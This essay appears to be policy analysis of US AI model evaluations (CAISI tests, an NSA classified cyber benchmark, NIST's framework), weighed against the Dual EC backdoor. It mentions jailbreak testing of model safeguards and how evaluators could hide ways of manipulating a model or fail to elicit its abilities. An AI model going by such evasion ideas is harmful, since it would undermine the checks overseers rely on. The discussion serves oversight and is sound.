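The results for DeepSeek V4 Pro illustrate the concern. By DeepSeek's own figures, it matched American models that were about two months old, but in CAISI's tests it matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software, the model scored 74% against 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, it scored 44% against 78%, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*.

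These numbers do not prove that DeepSeek trained on the public questions, because the two tests measure different skills and developers naturally report the benchmarks on which they do well. CAISI says it chose its tests before seeing the results, which would rule out picking tests because DeepSeek did badly on them. Even so, a public test alone would have made the model look better.

Secrecy can also keep useful information from attackers. Hickok acknowledges that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which hacking methods the government can and can't detect. A published list of dangerous biology questions, with models' answers, could help someone who wanted to do harm.

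But neither reason requires the government to hide a whole evaluation. The GLM-5.2 report withholds its private questions but describes the tests and gives scores with margins of error. One safeguards test, for example, consists of 30 requests for help with hacking. The report lists the kinds of activity they cover and explains that CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model. Even some hacking tests are fully public. ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether models can exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. These flaws already have fixes, so publishing the test helps attackers less than publishing a list of new flaws would.

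Outsiders can also check secret material under controlled conditions. Reviewers with security clearances could inspect the NSA's questions and scoring, then publish a summary of their methods and any disagreements. NIST is launching a programme that offers researchers a closed environment for running evaluations, called a sequestered testbed. CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops ways to analyse data without revealing it.

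Cryptography offers a partial solution too. Before testing a model, the government could publish a hash of its questions, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters them. When it later retired and released the questions, anyone could confirm that they were the originals. This would reveal any changes made after the results came in, but, as with the hashed curve seeds, it could not show that the original choice was fair.

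### Would other governments catch a flawed test?

Several governments already compare their methods for testing AI through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. It first met in November 2024, when it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. For its first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1. The British and American institutes also tested OpenAI's o1 together before its release in December 2024, and NIST lists further joint work by the two in 2026.

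A second team can spot a mistake in how the first ran a test, or a score that someone has changed. It is less likely to notice a dangerous ability that neither team thought to look for. The network has published a list of shared practices and open questions, which makes results easier to compare. But shared methods can also lead several teams to make the same mistake, much as ISO and NIST both approved Dual EC.

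Four of the founding members, Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, also belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Their governments rely on the NSA for intelligence and would find it awkward to judge a dispute about the agency. China would have the strongest motive to look for faults in American tests, but it was not a founding member, and many Western governments would doubt its conclusions.

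The network would be a better check if its members sometimes tested the same model separately, each with its own private questions, and published their disagreements. Britain's better-funded institute could afford this. But developers would have to give the other institutes similar access to their models. And no foreign institute can check the NSA's benchmark unless the United States shares it.

### A duty to answer critics

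None of these measures would help if officials could ignore the results. NIST received warnings about Dual EC before approving it, and no rule required the agency to resolve them first.

CAISI already invites criticism of some of its methods. It is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring "uplift", or how much AI improves people's ability to do something. But an agency can receive a serious objection during a comment period and proceed without addressing it. A stronger rule would require the agency to answer each substantial technical objection in writing before relying on a test, and would let someone other than the test's author decide whether the answer was good enough.

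Cleared reviewers of a classified benchmark would need the right to take unresolved objections directly to Congress, because they could not take them to the press, as critics of a public test can, or to a blog, as Hartford did.

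## How far does the comparison between Dual EC and AI evaluations hold?

Dual EC looked sound to its users, but anyone who held a secret number could predict its output. An AI evaluation is comparable only if it gives one agency a similar hidden advantage. How likely that is depends on whether a critic means NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, CAISI's tests or the NSA's classified benchmark.

| | Dual EC | AI Risk Management Framework | CAISI's tests | NSA's benchmark |
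|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | A generator that runs inside products | Written guidance | Measurements of AI models | Measurements of AI models' cyber abilities |
| What is secret | The number linking P and Q | Nothing in the text | Some questions and results | Questions, threshold, and any results officials don't share |
| Who can opt out | Everyone, but users who wanted certification needed the NSA's points | Everyone | Developers, unless anyone can download their model | Developers can refuse access but not the label |
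| Who can check it | Anyone with the mathematics | Any reader | Readers of its reports, and evaluators with access to the same model | People with security clearance |

### What would a backdoor be?

Nobody has produced public evidence that the US government has rigged an AI evaluation. Only some of the ways it could do so would resemble Dual EC.

The framework resembles Dual EC the least. It is public prose and contains no secret parameter that an agency could use as a key. Its writers could omit or downplay a hazard, but readers can notice that, and it would not give anyone access to a company's systems.

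A test could also leave out a hazard, as the forum commenter imagined. Usually this would be ordinary bias, which would falsely reassure the public but wouldn't let the agency do anything new with the model. It would be closer to Dual EC if the testers knew a way to manipulate a model and kept quiet so that the government could use it later. Even then, the secret would be less safe than Dual EC's, because another tester might find the same trick, while it is infeasible for outsiders to work out d.

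An agency could set a threshold to suit itself, and the NSA has done something similar. In the 1970s it evaluated proposals for the Data Encryption Standard, which protected sensitive civilian data, because NIST had no cryptographers. According to Kostyuk and Landau, an internal NSA history confirms that the agency forced through a 56-bit key instead of the 64-bit key that IBM, the designer, wanted, which left 1/256 as many keys to try. But the shorter key helped anyone with enough computing power, not only the NSA, and critics could see its length and object. The threshold for covered frontier models is classified, so outsiders could not tell whether officials had set it low to bring more models to the NSA for early access, or high to spare companies the label.

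Suppressing a result takes no technical skill. Tillipman (2026) writes in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* that CAISI kept testing internally during the reported halt to its publications. Withholding results gives officials a political advantage, because they know more than the public about a model's dangers, but it does not give them access to anyone's systems.

The closest match to Dual EC would be an agency that kept secret the software vulnerabilities it found during testing and used them for espionage. Executive Order 14409 set up a clearinghouse under the Treasury to find such flaws and coordinate patches, with the NSA as one of its advisers. However, the order's text in the Federal Register doesn't require the NSA to pass on every flaw it finds while testing a model.

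The NSA does not always want to keep software flaws secret. Healey and Daniel (2026) write in *After the Flood* that some were so dangerous that the NSA's own hackers wanted to tell the software's makers. Healey had earlier estimated that the NSA's stockpile contained only dozens of flaws, surprising an audience that had mostly guessed hundreds (Fortune, 2016). But that estimate long predates Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which Breaking Defense says can find thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software.

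Keeping a flaw secret would give the agency hidden access to other people's systems, as Dual EC's secret number would. But the agency would have found the weakness rather than planted it, and the model's test score could still be accurate. The agency's advantage also might not last, because someone using another model could find the same flaw. Aspen Digital reports that a researcher has already found new vulnerabilities with Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that anyone can download and run.

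### Can voluntary rules bind?

Dual EC was optional, but federal certification steered its users towards the NSA's points. Several lawyers expect federal purchasing to have a similar effect on the voluntary AI programme.

Tillipman makes the most detailed case that government purchasing could push AI developers to participate. Congress could require participation when agencies buy AI, or the White House could do so through purchasing policy, without a new law. FedRAMP, the federal security programme for cloud services, began as guidance, soon became a practical condition of selling to the government, and was only later written into law. Individual agencies could also rate participants more highly when comparing bids. Tillipman thinks such a preference can be more powerful at first than a formal requirement, because companies adapt before anyone announces a mandate. Contractors can pass the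 demand on to their suppliers, so a developer might face pressure to participate even without a government contract.

The covered label is a warning about a model's abilities, not an endorsement. But government buyers mostly can't test a leading model themselves, and Tillipman expects them to give weight to whether a developer has been through the process. The law firm Fenwick notes in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the government is a major customer of many developers. A legal commentary on Mondaq says companies that refuse to take part could face national security scrutiny and damage to their reputations.

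These predictions don't show that an agency has yet made participation a condition of a contract. Government actions outside the order are firmer evidence of pressure. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models. The rule covered access by any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a contract dispute. A court temporarily blocked that designation, but other developers had seen what could happen to a company that defied the government.

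Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that the White House could not lawfully create a licence for new models without statutory authority. The White House could still gain a great deal of control if the companies cooperate. The order doesn't define a "trusted partner" or limit how long such partners can have exclusive access to a model, so the government and a few leading firms could in theory keep a model from the public indefinitely.

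NIST's voluntary documents can gain force in the same way. In 2016 the government began using the five main functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework in annual audits of federal agencies, without a new law or executive order, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Choi (2024) explains in *NIST's Software Un-Standards* that a 2018 Ohio law protects businesses from liability for data breaches if they follow that framework or a similar one. Lawmakers could treat the AI Risk Management Framework similarly.

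So calling the AI programme "voluntary" does little to distinguish it from Dual EC. A better distinction is that Dual EC was a component that ran inside every product that used it, so someone with the secret could have decrypted connection after connection without anybody making another decision. An evaluation is a judgement that only informs a decision, which officials can revisit. The Commerce Department did so with Anthropic's models when it withdrew the June controls after a new assessment of the risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported.

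This protection has limits. Executive Order 14409 gives developers no right to see the NSA's assessment or have a court review it. If a faulty test leads a company to release a dangerous model's weights, nobody can recall the copies.

### Finding a flaw and replacing a test

Shumow and Ferguson showed with a few lines of algebra that Dual EC could hide a backdoor. No equivalent calculation exists for an AI evaluation, because nobody can prove that a set of questions covers every danger. A low score on hacking tasks may mean that the model is harmless, that the testers failed to bring out its abilities, or that the tasks left out what it does best. Anyone who doubts the result has to test the model again.

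Other evaluators can check a government's evaluation if they have access to the model. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3 together and found its cyber abilities well below those of the newest leading models but above those of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model. Anyone with enough computing power could check these findings, since Kimi K3's weights are public. Closed models are harder to check, though the NSA's British counterparts have said they can use Mythos through the AI Security Institute, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). According to DiMolfetta, the White House told developers in August that the NSA-led programme would not cover open-weight models. The programme therefore leaves out the models that outsiders could most easily use to check the government's work.

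A buyer who distrusts CAISI's scores can look for someone else's, much as users of Dual EC could switch to another generator. A developer that disagrees with the NSA can commission its own tests, but only the NSA's director decides whether a model is covered.

The classified benchmark is also harder to inspect than Dual EC was. Cryptographers expect everything about an encryption method except the key to be public, and they call secret methods "snake oil". They had the full Dual EC algorithm and lacked only the number that linked its points. Tillipman similarly accepts secret questions and attack methods in AI tests but objects to a secret standard. She would have CAISI maintain a public standard and the NSA contribute classified details about threats.

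Outsiders have learned little about the programme. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House had completed its framework by early August. The advocacy group Protect Democracy then sued federal agencies for information about it (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government soon handed over 132 pages of records, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) described the framework as only "very partly" revealed. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that the classified criteria also escape the public comment that federal standards usually receive. Dual EC's critics could at least send NIST their objections to a draft, whereas a comparable mistake in the benchmark might come to light only through a leak.

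### Motive and expertise

The NSA's conflict of interest in cryptography applies almost unchanged to AI, because AI models can help it both protect US networks and break into foreign ones. According to a *New York Times* report that DiMolfetta cites, the agency has been using Mythos experimentally to test the defences of US military networks. It has also been assessing how well the model finds weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The NSA may therefore want to use a model for the same capabilities that lead it to label the model dangerous.

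It is less obvious which way the NSA's interests would bias an AI evaluation. With Dual EC, the agency could have gained from the spread of a weak product that looked strong. With a powerful hacking model, it might gain more if evaluators were too quick to call the model dangerous, because it could then try the model early while rivals waited. The forum commenter feared the opposite, that a rigged evaluation would let something dangerous pass.

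The NSA also has reasons to be honest, because American agencies and companies will depend on these models and a hidden weakness could hurt them as much as anyone. But this was also true of encryption, and the Juniper breach suggests that an agency can misjudge how long a weakness will benefit only its own side.

The strongest argument for giving the NSA a role is that it knows more about hacking than any civilian agency. Tens of thousands of people work at its headquarters complex, and VandeHei thinks no other federal agency could handle an unexpected encryption crisis.

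VandeHei's similar claim about testing the best models is too strong, though. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models. Tillipman accepts that CAISI lacks money and a firm legal basis but thinks Congress should provide both instead of leaving the decision to the NSA. But the models already exist, and Congress may take years to act.

Keeping the NSA out could also make oversight worse. After Trump cancelled the signing of an earlier draft of the order, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that without a settled process, the government would still get access to models through back channels, on terms that changed from case to case. They conceded that a benchmark hidden from the public would let officials favor some companies over others, but thought this drawback worth accepting. Another article in Just Security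 calls the benchmark worthwhile, partly because cyber ability is easier to test than many other dangers, and says the order's main flaw is that it does not make review mandatory.

If distrust of the NSA ended government testing, companies would police themselves, and they have a commercial interest in passing their own models. The NSA's expertise is a good reason to let it test models and advise on threats, but a weaker reason to let it judge its own work, because NIST's reliance on that expertise contributed to the failure of Dual EC.

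### Weak standards need no saboteur

A standard can also fail because it requires too little. Choi argues that NIST's frameworks for software and AI are not standards in the usual sense, because they allow a wide range of practices instead of making them uniform.

NIST once tried to write stricter rules. In the decade after Congress gave it the task in 1965, it put nearly four-fifths of its budget for this work into computing standards but produced only 27, mostly on simple matters such as magnetic tape and codes for states and counties. Its standards for programming languages could not keep up with private companies. By early 2024 NIST had withdrawn nearly all its formal computing standards, and the main ones left were for encryption. Choi thinks encryption was an exception because the task is so narrow.

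Dual EC therefore came from the one area of software where NIST's rules are exact enough to hide a backdoor. The AI Risk Management Framework is too open-ended for that, but for the same reason an organisation could follow it conscientiously and still release an unsafe system. If a law like Ohio's then protected that organisation from lawsuits, the framework would have legal force without anyone having shown that it works.

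Choi's evidence comes mainly from the history of NIST's software standards, not from a study of companies that adopt the AI framework. The framework's looseness may also be an honest response to a field in which nobody yet knows the right rules. Choi takes NIST's retreat as a sign that uniform federal mandates are a poor fit for software. Either way, publishing more or excluding the NSA would not solve the problem. NIST would need evidence that organisations using the framework have fewer failures than similar ones that don't.
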